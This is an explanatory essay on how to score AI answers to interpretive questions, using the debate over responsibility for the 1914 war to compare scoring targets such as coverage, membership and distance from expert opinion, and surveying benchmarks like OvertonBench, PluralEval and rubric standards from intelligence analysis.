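# Grading AI outputs when the correct answer is an interpretation rather than a fact

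## What makes a question interpretive and what can still be checked

AI developers grade their models' answers both to measure how good a model is (evaluation) and to improve the next version (training). If the question asks for a sum or a capital city, the grader compares the answer with a known one. Many questions people ask chatbots have no such answer, such as what caused a war, what a statute means, or whether a philosopher's argument succeeds. A question is *interpretive* when informed people can agree on the available facts and still defend different answers. A *reading* is one such answer, together with the account of the evidence that supports it. A reading is *defensible* if it fits the established facts and competent judges accept it as reasonable, including judges who hold a different reading.

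Grading uses much the same tools for every kind of question. *Raters* are people who score answers or pick the better of two, often using a *rubric*, a written list of criteria with levels or points. Since people are slow and expensive, developers hand much of this work to an *AI judge*, a language model that they prompt to grade another model's answers. They may also train a *reward model* on many human preferences or grades until it can predict them and so score new answers. In reinforcement learning, the model under training writes answers, a reward model, judge or automatic check scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. A flaw in the scoring therefore does more damage in training, where it changes how the model writes, than in evaluation, where it misleads whoever reads the results.

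### The question of 1914

The much-debated question of who or what was chiefly responsible for war in 1914 illustrates most of the difficulty. The outline of events is agreed. On 28 June a Bosnian Serb, Gavrilo Princip, shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. On 5 July Germany promised Austria-Hungary unconditional support, a promise known as the blank cheque. Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war on it on 28 July. Russia mobilised on 30 July, and by 4 August Germany, Russia, France and Britain were all at war.

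Annika Mombauer's *Guilt or Responsibility?* (2015) traces a century of argument over who was responsible for the First World War. In the 1960s the German historian Fritz Fischer argued that the leaders in Berlin had deliberately started a premeditated war. Few historians accepted his whole thesis, but by the 1980s most agreed that Germany bore more responsibility than any other great power. In 2012 Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* described the July 1914 crisis as "the fruit of a shared political culture" and rejected the hunt for a guilty party altogether. When the BBC's *World War One* (2014) asked ten historians who started the war, Mombauer answered that Vienna's leaders chose war against Serbia at the beginning of July, and that Germany's leaders made it possible by backing them.

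That gives three readings: Germany was chiefly responsible (after Fischer), the powers shared responsibility and none stands out (after Clark), or Vienna and Berlin were jointly responsible (after Mombauer). These form a *reference set*, the list of defensible readings against which a grader marks an answer. It is less clear whether a fourth reading belongs in the set. In 2011 Sean McMeekin put primary responsibility on Russia, which in his account went to war to win Constantinople and the Straits. According to Mombauer, he failed to convince most of his colleagues, though he led some to look again at Russia's role.

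### Three reasons for more than one answer

A question can be open to interpretation because of its wording. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas et al., 2024) calls a task ambiguous when it contains too little information to single out one interpretation, and vague when it is unclear which cases its terms cover. Either problem can cause *task indeterminacy*, in which some test items have more than one correct response. In the paper's example, raters are asked whether the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American rater may think of Green Bay Packers football fans and answer no, while a Dutch rater may connect the word with a slur from the Second World War and answer yes. The paper defines an item's *valid response set* as every response that is correct under at least one reasonable interpretation, which here includes both yes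 and no.

Standard practice boils the raters' responses down to a single "gold label" and scores a model by how often it matches:

measured performance = P(response = gold label)

Guerdan and colleagues count a response as correct if it falls anywhere in the valid set:

true performance = P(response ∈ valid response set)

In a simulation with randomly generated data, they found that the gold-label score underestimates true performance, and that the gap widens as the share of indeterminate items grows. Working out the valid set for every item would cost too much, so they propose estimating bounds on true performance instead. Suppose, for example, that a model matches the gold label on 70 of 100 items, each gold label is itself a valid response, and an evaluator estimates from a sample that 20 items are indeterminate. At most 20 of the 30 mismatches can then be valid responses, so true performance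 lies between 70 and 90 per cent. If the evaluator also knows which 20 items are indeterminate, and the model missed the gold label on only 8 of them, the range narrows to between 70 and 78 per cent.

Guerdan and colleagues limit the method to forced-choice tasks, which excludes an essay on 1914. Grading an essay by whether its answer belongs to the set of acceptable answers would give the single word "Germany" the same full mark as a page of argument. Their diagnosis still applies to the essay question. "Chiefly" is vague, and "responsible" can mean that someone contributed causally or that someone deserves blame. "War" can mean the Austro-Serbian war of 28 July or the European war of the following week, so a person can name Vienna for one and Berlin for the other without contradiction.

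Rewording the question or asking the user what she meant can resolve ambiguity, and the scoring has to allow for both. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) tested models by having them answer questions directly and by having them judge whether a question was ambiguous. It also sorted the replies into direct answers, clarifying questions and refusals. The models recognised ambiguity but rarely asked about it. A grader who only compares replies with reference answers will not reward models for asking, because a clarifying question matches no reference answer.

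Missing evidence is a different problem. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had some expectation of what Russia would do when Berlin issued the blank cheque, whether or not a document records it. The question of what he expected therefore has one true answer, though historians may be unable to establish it. The record of 1914 is also misleading. In *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, Mulligan (2016) reports that the forty-odd volumes of documents the German Foreign Office published in the 1920s omitted some of Kaiser Wilhelm II's revealing marginal notes and included falsified documents. Harold Temperley, a historian who worked on the equivalent British series, admitted, "We cannot, of course, tell the whole truth." Because other ministries' papers were mostly closed, historians generally assumed that foreign ministries had made the key decisions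 and played down the military's role.

At most one of several conflicting answers is true here, so a grader should not give full credit to every answer that somebody defends. The grader should reward answers whose confidence matches the evidence and that explain what further evidence would settle the question. If a decisive document turns up later, the grader can score the old answers against it.

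Documents cannot settle a disagreement between competent people who apply different standards. The historians in the BBC's collection agree on most of the events but disagree about what makes a government responsible for them. Max Hastings judges governments by their power to stop the war, and he gives Germany the largest share of responsibility because it alone could have done so at any time in July, by withdrawing the blank cheque. McMeekin emphasizes the decision that turned a Balkan conflict into a European one, which he attributes to Russia. David Stevenson grants that Britain might have helped avert the war by making its position clear earlier, but he calls that responsibility "passive rather than active", so he gives acts more weight than omissions. Others decline to assign responsibility. The French historian Pierre Renouvin, as Mulligan recounts, wrote between the wars that the historian's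 task was to explain and not to assign responsibility, although his own books held German and Austro-Hungarian leaders primarily responsible.

In this kind of disagreement, the grader has to check whether the answer states its standard, applies it evenly to every government and treats rival standards fairly. Probabilities are also hard to grade, because no event will ever show that 60 per cent was too high.

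Most real questions, including the 1914 question, mix all three troubles. They are still worth separating before writing a scoring scheme, because the remedy for one does harm when a grader applies it to another. If the grader treats Bethmann Hollweg's expectations as a matter of standards, the model learns that all views about a plain fact are equally good. If the grader treats a clash of standards as missing evidence, the model learns to answer that future research will settle a question that research cannot settle.

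### One correct interpretation, or several

Philosophers and literary critics have argued for decades over whether interpretations based on different standards can be equally valid. Pol Vandevelde surveys the argument in *The Debate between Monism and Pluralism* (2005). Monists hold that a text ideally has one correct interpretation, while pluralists hold that it can have several equally valid ones.

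The American critic E. D. Hirsch, a monist, separates the meaning of a text from its significance in *The Aims of Interpretation* (1976). Significance is the text's meaning in relation to something outside it, such as a later era or a foreign system of values. It changes with the reader's situation, but he argues that meaning must stay fixed, or nobody could know anything about what a text means. He reports that a theorist who denied that an interpretation could be correct once told him he had interpreted the theorist's writings incorrectly. Hirsch thinks interpreters should look for the author's meaning. An example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Art and Interpretation* shows the appeal of this view. Many readers took Daniel Defoe's pamphlet *The Shortest Way with the Dissenters* for a sincere attack on the Dissenters, and only Defoe's intention seems to make it ironic. Yet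 Hirsch grants that authorial intention is not the only possible norm, and that choosing it is an ethical decision that the nature of texts does not force on the reader. If so, a critic who chooses another norm has made no factual mistake.

Michael Krausz (1993), in *Rightness and Reasons*, calls the one-answer view "singularism" and rejects it for several cultural practices, including history. He proposes a more modest claim, "multiplism". Dalke (2003), in *Interpretation and Its Objects*, summarises a talk in which Krausz explained the difference. Singularists say that every object has a single admissible interpretation, while multiplists say only that some objects have more than one, so one good counterexample would refute singularism. Krausz's candidates include Van Gogh's *The Potato Eaters*, which critics may admissibly interpret along formalist, psychoanalytic, Marxist or feminist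 lines. He means the question to apply at an "end of inquiry", when informed practitioners may agree that they have all the pertinent evidence and argument, so his claim does not concern disagreements that arise from missing documents.

Nicholas Maxwell, in *Art as Its Own Interpretation*, answers Krausz by suggesting that many apparently rival interpretations do not conflict because they address different audiences and different questions. It is useful to check any reference set for such differences. Fischer's account of decisions in Berlin and Clark's account of how the whole crisis unfolded could both be largely right, but "Germany was chiefly responsible" and "no power stands out" cannot both be right by the same standard of responsibility. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatible interpretations* notes that two incompatible interpretations may be equally acceptable but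 cannot both be true without qualification. In *Artworks* (1997), the philosopher of art Robert Stecker holds that all the true interpretations of a work combine into one comprehensive true interpretation, and that critics may also accept many others because they help people appreciate the work.

Allowing several interpretations does not make every interpretation acceptable. Joseph Margolis, one of the firmest pluralists in Vandevelde's survey, requires an interpretation to be compatible with the describable features of the work and to follow canons that belong to a continuing tradition of interpretation. The second condition is looser because traditions change, but the first alone rules out many bad readings. Admissible readings also need not be ranked equally. A review of Vandevelde's book *The Task of the Interpreter* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* distinguishes reasons meant to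 convince others that a reading is admissible from reasons that explain why someone prefers it among the admissible ones. Someone can therefore have reasons for preferring one reading without implying that the others are wrong.

Much of this literature is about texts and works of art, and only some of it applies to a war. Hirsch prefers to choose between readings by the author's intention, but the July Crisis has no author. Monists and pluralists both rule out readings that contradict the record, and that test does apply to a war. A grader can start by checking a reading against the record without taking either side.

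### What a grader can check

An answer about 1914 contains many statements that are either right or wrong. Russia mobilised on 30 July. An answer that puts this before the Austro-Hungarian ultimatum of 23 July is wrong under every interpretation, and any argument that depends on that order also fails. It is just as easy to check whether Clark wrote the words an answer attributes to him.

Attribution needs more care, because summaries of famous views often oversimplify them. As Mombauer points out, even Fischer did not attribute all the responsibility to Germany. An answer that says he did repeats a charge made by some of his critics. The date of a view also matters. McMeekin put primary responsibility on St Petersburg in his 2011 book, but in 2014 he told the BBC that all five great powers and Serbia had unleashed the war. "McMeekin blames Russia" is therefore a fair summary of the book but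 oversimplifies his views as a whole.

A grader can check the logical steps of an argument even when they can't check its conclusion. For example, an answer might argue that Russia was chiefly responsible for the First World War because it mobilised before Germany. The premise is true, but the conclusion also depends on the assumption that whoever mobilises first bears the main responsibility. Renouvin knew about the Russian mobilisation but found German and Austro-Hungarian risk-taking more decisive. The German historian Thomas Nipperdey thought the mobilisation was as decisive as Germany's "blank cheque" to Austria-Hungary. A grader can notice that the answer has left out the premise on which they differ without deciding which historian is right.

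These checks can fail when the reference is wrong. The Yellow Book, the French government's official collection of diplomatic documents from 1914, presented Russia's general mobilisation as a response to Austria-Hungary's, when Russia's came first. A fact-checker who trusted it would have marked a true sentence false. An answer can also mislead without containing a false sentence. Mombauer observes that *The Sleepwalkers* leaves out much of the evidence for German scheming before the war, and that a fuller account would surely have made Germany look worse. To catch such an omission, the grader needs a list of the evidence a good answer should address, not only a list of facts to verify.

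### Three answers and an invented panel

Suppose ten historians read the evidence on 1914 and each choose one reading from the reference set. Five choose Germany, three choose shared responsibility, and two choose Austria-Hungary and Germany jointly. This panel is invented and does not estimate opinion among historians. The ten real historians in the BBC's collection divided differently: four named Austria-Hungary and Germany, two named Germany, two named all six powers, one named Austria-Hungary, Germany and Russia, and one named Serbia.

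Suppose an AI system gives three answers to the question, which are also invented. Answer A states as certain that Germany was chiefly responsible. Answer B argues for the same reading, weighs the other two against it, and gives the three readings probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. Answer C calls all three equally good without weighing them. Every date, quotation and attribution in the three answers is correct, so a fact-checker would give them the same mark.

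## Deciding what earns credit and which readings count

Since the fact-checker gives Answers A, B and C the same mark, the grader needs another standard to tell them apart. She can compare each answer with the one reading she considers best, or accept any reading in the reference set. She can also count how many of the set's readings an answer represents, or compare the weight it gives each reading with the spread of expert opinion. Her choice changes which answer scores highest. The result also depends on who chooses the readings in the reference set, and most of the difficulty lies in that choice.

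### Four targets for the score

The simplest target is a single reference reading:

match = 1 if the answer prefers the reference reading, otherwise 0

Two graders will seldom disagree about this score, and it suits questions that have one true answer. If the question is who was responsible for the war in 1914, the grader would probably pick the panel's most common reading, that Germany was chiefly responsible. A and B then score 1, and C, which doesn't favour any reading, scores 0. Five of the ten historians on the panel would also score 0 because they chose other readings, even though they made no mistake. A model trained on this score learns to give the most common reading and gains nothing by mentioning others.

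A more tolerant grader accepts any reading in the reference set. If R is the reference set and E is the set of readings that an answer endorses as acceptable, then

membership = |E ∩ R| / |E|

which is the share of the endorsed readings that belong to the set. No historian on the panel loses marks under this rule. A endorses one reading, B one and C three, all from the set, so all three answers score 1. Membership catches an answer that defends something indefensible, but it can't do much more than that.

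Coverage turns the comparison round and starts from the set. If D is the set of readings that an answer represents adequately, then

coverage = |D ∩ R| / |R|

Suppose Answer C describes each reading well enough for its supporters to recognise it. C and B then score 1, and A scores 1/3. This result is partly reasonable, because either B or C would help a reader understand the dispute better than A would. But B weighed the three readings and C did not, yet they get the same score for coverage. Scoring by coverage also rewards a model for writing longer answers that mention everything.

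Membership and coverage can conflict. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, measured versions of both by comparing models' responses to open-ended tasks with people's. In their small example, people suggest four uses for a rope and a model suggests three. The model comes close to three of the four human suggestions, for a coverage of 3/4, and two of its own three suggestions resemble something a person said, for a membership score of 2/3. They also raised the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. On a task of this kind, the average coverage of five models rose from 0.21 to 0.50, while membership fell from 0.97 to 0.92. A fresh sample of people, equal in size, scored 0.89 on coverage and 0.90 on membership, which is a fairer standard than 1. The method treats responses as matching when a language model places their meanings close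 together. That may be too coarse for history, where "Germany was chiefly responsible" and "Russia was chiefly responsible" differ by one word.

If the grader knows how the panel divided, she can compare the answer with the whole division:

distance = ½ × Σ |q(r) − p(r)|

Here q(r) is the weight that the answer gives to reading r, p(r) is the share of the panel that holds it, and Σ adds up the gaps over all the readings. The result is called the total variation distance. It is the amount of weight that would have to move for the answer to match the panel, so lower is better. A puts all its weight on Germany, and half of that would have to move, so its distance is 0.5. C's "equally good" means a third for each reading, which gives ½ × (0.17 + 0.03 + 0.13), or about 0.17. B's probabilities match the panel exactly, so its distance is 0.

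| Target | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the most common reading | 1 | 1 | 0 | A and B tie, then C |
| Membership in the reference set | 1 | 1 | 1 | All tie |
| Coverage of the reference set | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | B and C tie, then A |
| Distance from the panel's split (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.17 | B, then C, then A |

The confident answer beats the noncommittal one under the single reference and loses to it under coverage and distance. B never loses, but that is partly because its invented probabilities were copied from the invented panel. A fourth answer might weigh the evidence just as carefully as B and give 60 per cent to Vienna and Berlin being jointly responsible, with 20 per cent for each of the other readings. Its distance from the panel would be 0.40, much worse than that of C, which weighed no evidence. A grader who uses distance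 alone therefore penalises a well-argued minority judgement while accepting an answer with no argument behind it. Whether the panel's shares should be treated as probabilities at all is a separate problem.

Distance has another weakness when evaluators measure it across many answers rather than within one. Half of a model's users could read only that Germany was responsible, 30 per cent that the powers shared responsibility, and the rest that Vienna and Berlin were jointly responsible. Taken together, the answers would match the panel perfectly, but every user would get a one-sided account.

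For an open question like the one about 1914, coverage is probably the best of the four to start from, as long as the grader also checks membership and doesn't mistake either for a judgement of the reasoning.

### How intelligence agencies grade analysis

Intelligence agencies faced the same choice long before AI developers did, because their analysts also write from incomplete evidence. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, describes three tests that agencies have applied to a finished product: whether it met the profession's standards, whether its judgements were accurate, and whether it influenced a decision.

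The American standards, in a directive known as ICD 203, require analysts to explain their uncertainty, analyse alternatives, argue clearly and make accurate judgements, among other things. Two graders score a product from 0 to 3 on each standard and agree on a grade, which a third grader reviews. Graders normally skip the accuracy standard because accuracy is so hard to determine, so a product can get high marks and still be wrong. Riehle also cites a warning that tired graders may look for the outward signs of good analysis and miss its quality.

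Agencies that did try to grade accuracy found it difficult. In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its assessments of communist intentions and classed 25 as proved correct, three as incorrect and eight as "not yet proved incorrect". The reviewers admitted that they had sometimes drafted judgements equivocally, which left them a wide margin of error. They also noted that the committee had missed the Berlin Blockade and the North Korean attack on South Korea, failures that a count of right and wrong assessments leaves out. In a later Canadian study of intelligence forecasts, analysts had stated only 80 per cent of them clearly enough to be judged.

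The effect on a decision is even harder to trace, and it can be a poor sign of quality. In October 1990 an American estimate predicted that Yugoslavia would break up within about a year, with serious violence between its peoples. The estimate was well written and correct, but it had little influence on policy. According to research that Riehle cites, officials were preoccupied with other crises, and two senior officials thought they knew Yugoslavia too well to accept the conclusion.

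For AI answers, the accuracy test means comparing an answer with a single reference, and no later event will supply that reference for the question of who was to blame in 1914. The effect test means asking users whether an answer helped or convinced them. AI developers can collect far more of this feedback than an agency can, but a reader may well find A more convincing than B because A admits no doubt. The test against standards suggests a fifth target, the quality of the argument, which a grader can assess without deciding whether the conclusion is right.

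### Surveying people

Coverage and distance both require a set of readings, and the set matters more once developers train on the score, as *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) does with coverage. The most direct way to build the set is to ask people. An evaluator working on 1914 could ask historians which reading they hold and, separately, which other readings a competent colleague could hold. She could use the first answers to measure the spread of opinion and the second to decide which readings belong in the set. For a question about personal values, where nobody has special expertise, she could ask the public.

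Much of the research on public views takes its vocabulary from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). The paper calls a model "Overton pluralistic" if it presents a spectrum of reasonable responses. The term comes from the Overton window, the range of positions a society accepts in public debate. A model is "distributionally pluralistic" if its answers match a population's mix of views, and "steerable" if it can adopt a particular perspective. Steerability matters when a user asks for the best case against Russia, but not when she asks who was responsible.

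*Modular Pluralism* (2024) made an early attempt to measure coverage. It took 3,132 situations from a dataset that lists the values at stake in each, and used a language model to judge how many of those values each response reflected. The lists contain the values that the dataset's makers thought relevant, and people who hold those values may not recognise themselves in the response.

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked people how well AI responses represented their own views. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions: 15 political questions from an earlier study of political slant in language models, and 45 about values and everyday life, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matching the population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each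 participant took three questions, so each question had about 60 participants. For each question, participants wrote a short statement of their own view and voted on whether they agreed with each of at least ten statements by other participants. They also read responses from eight models and rated from 1 to 5 how far each represented their perspective.

The researchers then grouped participants who agreed and disagreed with the same statements, and treated each group as one viewpoint. They used an adapted version of k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into clusters around shared centres, and chose the number of clusters for each question from the data. The groups were reasonably coherent. On average, members approved of 85 per cent of the statements they voted on from their own group and 49 per cent of those from outside it. A response covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating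 is at least 4 ("mostly represented"). A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions. A weighted version counts each viewpoint in proportion to its group's size.

On gun control, for example, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six viewpoints. About 61 per cent of participants called for stricter laws, and about 5 per cent held a mixed position. A response that represents only these two viewpoints scores 2/6, or 0.33, if all six count equally, and about 0.66 if each is weighted by the share of participants who held it.

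The scores below adjust for differences in difficulty between questions.

| Model | All 60 questions | All 60, weighted by group size | Political questions | Values questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| o4-mini | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
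| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

The ranking is not very firm. Only Gemma's full unweighted score differed from the average by more than chance would explain. DeepSeek V3 came first on the values questions and last on the political ones, so testing one kind of question reveals little about the other. Newer models do not necessarily do better. When the researchers had an AI judge predict how three later models would be rated on the political questions, o4-mini stayed first, ahead of Grok-4 and GPT-5.1, and Gemini 3 Pro came last. Covering exactly one viewpoint per question would earn an unweighted score of 0.17, while all eight models' responses combined would earn 0.69. Surprisingly, every model except DeepSeek V3 had a weighted score below 0.52, which is what covering only the largest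 group on every question would earn. The researchers suggest that ratings may vary more within large groups, which would make it harder for any response to reach an average of 4.

That threshold is a choice, and they tested its effect by lowering it in steps to 3.6. The top three models stayed the same, but the order below them shifted somewhat. The number of groups the algorithm finds may matter more. On a question about gay conversion, it found 13 groups among roughly 60 participants. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered two of them and scored 0.15, but those two contained 82 per cent of the participants. It is hard to say whether the model ignored eleven perspectives or the algorithm split a few dissenters into eleven groups. An evaluator should read the statements in each small group before penalizing a model for missing it.

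OvertonBench also bears on whether developers can get good coverage by aiming for political neutrality. For seven of the models, Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared coverage on the 15 political questions with scores from the earlier study, in which people had judged how far responses leaned towards one party. Models that seemed more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints, with a correlation of −0.41. A plausible explanation is that a bland centrist answer can seem neutral because it leaves out other views, while an answer that sets out several positions may strike a reader as biased. But with only seven models, a correlation at least this strong would appear by chance about a third of the time. The finding is better evidence that neutrality and coverage are different than that developers must trade one for the other.

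### Extracting readings from what people have written

Surveys are expensive, but people have already argued in writing about most interpretive questions. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) built a reference set from such arguments. Their framework, PluralEval, splits the comments in an online discussion into single opinions, groups those that express the same view, and summarises each group. An AI judge then checks which of these views a model's answer expresses. They applied it to about 1,200 threads from three Reddit communities where people ask about economics, politics and whether they have behaved badly towards someone.

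PluralEval reports recall, which is coverage under another name, and precision, which works much like membership: the share of an answer's opinions that match something in the reference set. It combines them in a single figure, F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. When users revealed their own belief in the question, the models' coverage of views fell. An evaluator who tests only neutrally worded questions will miss this drop.

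The weak point is the matching. During peer review, Mundada and colleagues had two people check 100 of the judge's decisions, split evenly between matches and non-matches, and the judge agreed with them 80 per cent of the time. Most of its errors were lenient, accepting opinions on the same topic that differed in substance. Mundada and colleagues argue that comparisons between models still hold because the leniency applies to every model, but a model that writes vaguely can benefit more from it than one that takes a clear position. In an essay on 1914, a sentence saying that Berlin's support for Vienna was decisive could count towards both the Germany reading and the joint one.

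A reviewer also objected that nobody had shown that people find answers with higher PluralEval scores more pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues replied that raters would first need to know every view in the crowd, which is difficult to arrange. They did test their clustering with human annotators, who preferred it to another method based on language models 65.5 per cent of the time for separating distinct opinions.

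Machine extraction can also add spurious readings to the reference set. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) tested language models on debates that combine the structured arguments of Kialo, a debating site, with the looser language of Reddit. The models tended to count too many viewpoints and to misread concessions, where a writer grants a point before arguing against it. A model could count a historian who writes "Russia mobilised first, but Germany had already made war likely" as supporting two readings. Each spurious reading lowers the coverage score of answers that rightly omit it, so someone who knows the subject should review the list.

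### An entry test for readings

OvertonBench follows *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* in calling an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The second criterion does little harm on a question such as how long a couple should wait before marrying, but on a historical question it counts any falsehood as reasonable if enough people believe it.

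An evaluator can prevent that by testing each reading in two steps. First, she states the reading in a sentence or two, along with the standard of responsibility it relies on, and drops it if it contradicts the established record. "Germany never promised Austria-Hungary its support" fails this step, however many people believe it. Second, she asks specialists, including some who hold rival readings, whether a competent colleague could defend it. Before she sees which readings pass, she should decide how many specialists must say yes.

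The second step gives a way to deal with Sean McMeekin's case against Russia. Most of his colleagues were unconvinced, but the test is whether they think his reading is reasonable. Mombauer notes that some re-examined Russia's role, which suggests at least some would think so. If his reading is added to the set, coverage falls to 1/4 for Answer A and 3/4 for B and C. The answers' distances from the panel don't change, because nobody on the invented panel holds his reading. A grader who uses only distance can therefore miss a reasonable reading because nobody in her sample holds it.

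Specialists can agree on a reading and still be wrong. A panel in the early 1960s might well have rejected Fritz Fischer's account of the origins of the First World War, yet by the 1980s most historians accepted a milder form of it. The evaluator should date the set of accepted readings, keep the rejected ones and the reasons for rejecting them, and reopen the question when new evidence or arguments appear.

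Without some test of this kind, coverage can reward the wrong answers. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of research up to October 2026, point out that a diverse response can include viewpoints that the relevant people do not support. They conclude that a claim about coverage needs evidence that the perspectives are valid. Suppose Answer C added a fourth reading, that the blank cheque never existed, and called it as good as the others. Its coverage would still be 1, but its membership score would fall to 3/4. If the grader combined the two as PluralEval does, C would get 0.86, while Answer A, which contains no false statement, would get 0.50. Because averaging penalizes C too little, a grader who cares about the record should refuse credit for coverage to any answer that endorses a reading that failed on the facts.

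C's addition is an extreme case of *false balance*, which means giving rival readings equal weight despite unequal evidence. Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) made false balance a level of the scoring scale in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* They collected 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions and wrote two accounts of each, one following mainstream scholarship and one following a distortion promoted by a government or movement. For example, the distorted account of the 1957 explosion of a Soviet nuclear waste tank at Kyshtym treats the explosion as a small industrial accident. They asked five models about each event in 11 formats, including a plain question, a textbook passage and a museum label.

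Three AI judges first decided whether each response was closer to the mainstream account. If it was not, they rated it 1 if it endorsed the distortion, 2 if it softened or omitted the worst facts, 3 if it presented a false balance, and 4 if it was mostly factual. Under neutral prompts, between 11 and 32 per cent of a model's responses failed the first test, but few of those endorsed the distortion outright. False balance accounted for 45 per cent of the failures of Grok-3-mini and 29 per cent of those of GPT-4.1-mini, which more often softened the facts. When the prompts explicitly asked for the distorted version, the failure rate rose to between 81 and 97 per cent.

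False balance and omission are more common than outright denial in these figures, but the figures are rough. Level 3 also includes responses that presented opposing views because the prompt asked for them, and one of the formats asks for debate arguments. The three judges chose exactly the same level only 59 per cent of the time. Ortu and colleagues compiled the accounts without professional historians and caution against treating either account as definitive.

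The benchmark also works only because each of its events has just one account that deserves belief. A grader who applied the same scale to 1914, with Fischer's reading as the factual account, would mark Answer B down for taking Clark seriously. She has to decide whether a question has rival defensible readings before treating balance as a fault. Even when the readings are defensible, Answer C is flawed because it calls them equal without giving a reason. It could have reached the same verdict legitimately by weighing them and finding them equally strong.

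### Recording whose views count

Wu and Bodhwani argue that a claim about pluralism means little until researchers specify whose judgements define success. Of the 29 studies that met their criteria for naming both a goal and a group of people, only four measured the coverage of viewpoints, and all four measured it across a whole population rather than separately by country or social group. One of PluralEval's reviewers noted that Reddit's users are disproportionately male.

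A model can match a population's overall answers while making large errors about the groups within it. In Wu and Bodhwani's hypothetical example, two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question. Eighty per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other say yes, but a model predicts the reverse. It correctly predicts that 50 per cent of the whole population says yes, yet it is off by 60 percentage points for each group. A similar error could occur with historians from two countries whose national traditions assign blame differently.

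Each reference set should therefore include a note saying who supplied the views, how the evaluator chose those people, when she asked them and the exact wording of the question. McMeekin's name would need a date beside it, since he gave different answers in 2011 and 2014. The number of people also matters, because if one historian on a panel of ten changes her mind, a tenth of the weight shifts.

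The results depend heavily on the choice of panel. Among the ten historians in the BBC's collection, the joint reading was the most common, and only two named Germany alone. If the grader treats "all six powers" as the shared-responsibility reading and measures against that split, the distances become 0.80 for Answer A, 0.40 for B and 0.27 for C. Changing the panel is enough to put C, which weighed nothing, ahead of B, which weighed everything. Neither panel is a proper sample of the profession, so a grader who had only these two should report both results and avoid ranking B against C by distance.

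## Writing a rubric for an interpretive analysis

A rubric can score the quality of an answer's argument, which distance from a panel doesn't measure. But the rubric's author has to keep her own conclusion about 1914 out of the criteria. This is hard because the criteria that are easiest to write and mark are the ones that name the right answer.

### Separating the facts from the reading

In the sciences, a criterion can often name the answer safely. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI benchmark that includes open-ended research problems, which forty-five scientists helped write. Each problem has a rubric that divides ten points among independent, "objectively assessable" items, and an answer succeeds if it earns at least seven. One item, about compounds called phthalocyanines, gives a full point for explaining that the traditional method forms all the molecule's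 nitrogen bridges in one step, which leaves chemists little control over them. An answer that mentions limits of the traditional method without this detail gets half a point. At least two other experts reviewed each problem, and the team dropped any on which writer and reviewer could not agree.

An author who copied this form for 1914 might write "correctly explains that Germany's blank cheque caused the war". This criterion combines a fact, that Germany promised its support on 5 July, with an interpretation of what the promise led to. The author should split it in two, so that a fact-checker can check the promise's date and content against the record and a historian can judge how well the answer argues from the promise to its conclusion.

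Historians who write rubrics for AI have mostly tested facts rather than interpretation. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark on the Chinese imperial examination, which selected civil servants for more than 1,300 years. Historians wrote its 400 questions and 10,891 criteria, about 27 per question, and sorted the criteria under nine abilities. "Fact organization" accounts for 59 per cent of the criteria, while "viewpoint integration", which covers the handling of conflicting views and records, accounts for only 97 of them, less than 1 per cent. The historians' reference answers follow the mainstream consensus but list the competing views on unsettled issues. The team discarded questions that were too contested for anyone to write stable criteria, so it might also have discarded the question of who was chiefly responsible for the war in 1914.

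Viewpoint integration was also the 18 models' weakest area. Most met between 2 and 12 per cent of its criteria, and the best met 23 per cent. Ninety-seven criteria are a small sample for comparing models, but the low scores suggest that a rubric consisting mainly of facts can miss the skill that matters most on an interpretive question.

### Criteria that any defensible reading can meet

The rubric's author can check each interpretive criterion by asking whether a good historian could earn full marks on it whichever reading in the reference set they hold. "Identifies Germany as chiefly responsible" fails because historians who hold other readings would lose marks. "States the strongest rival reading" passes because every reading in the set has rivals.

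The American directive on intelligence analysis, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), relies on criteria of this kind. Its text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), comes from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence and sets nine "tradecraft" standards. Analysts should:

1. describe the quality and credibility of their sources;
2. express and explain their uncertainty;
3. distinguish information from assumptions and judgements;
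4. analyse alternatives;
5. show why the analysis matters to its readers;
6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain how their judgements differ from earlier ones, or agree with them;
8. make accurate judgements;
9. use visual information where it helps.

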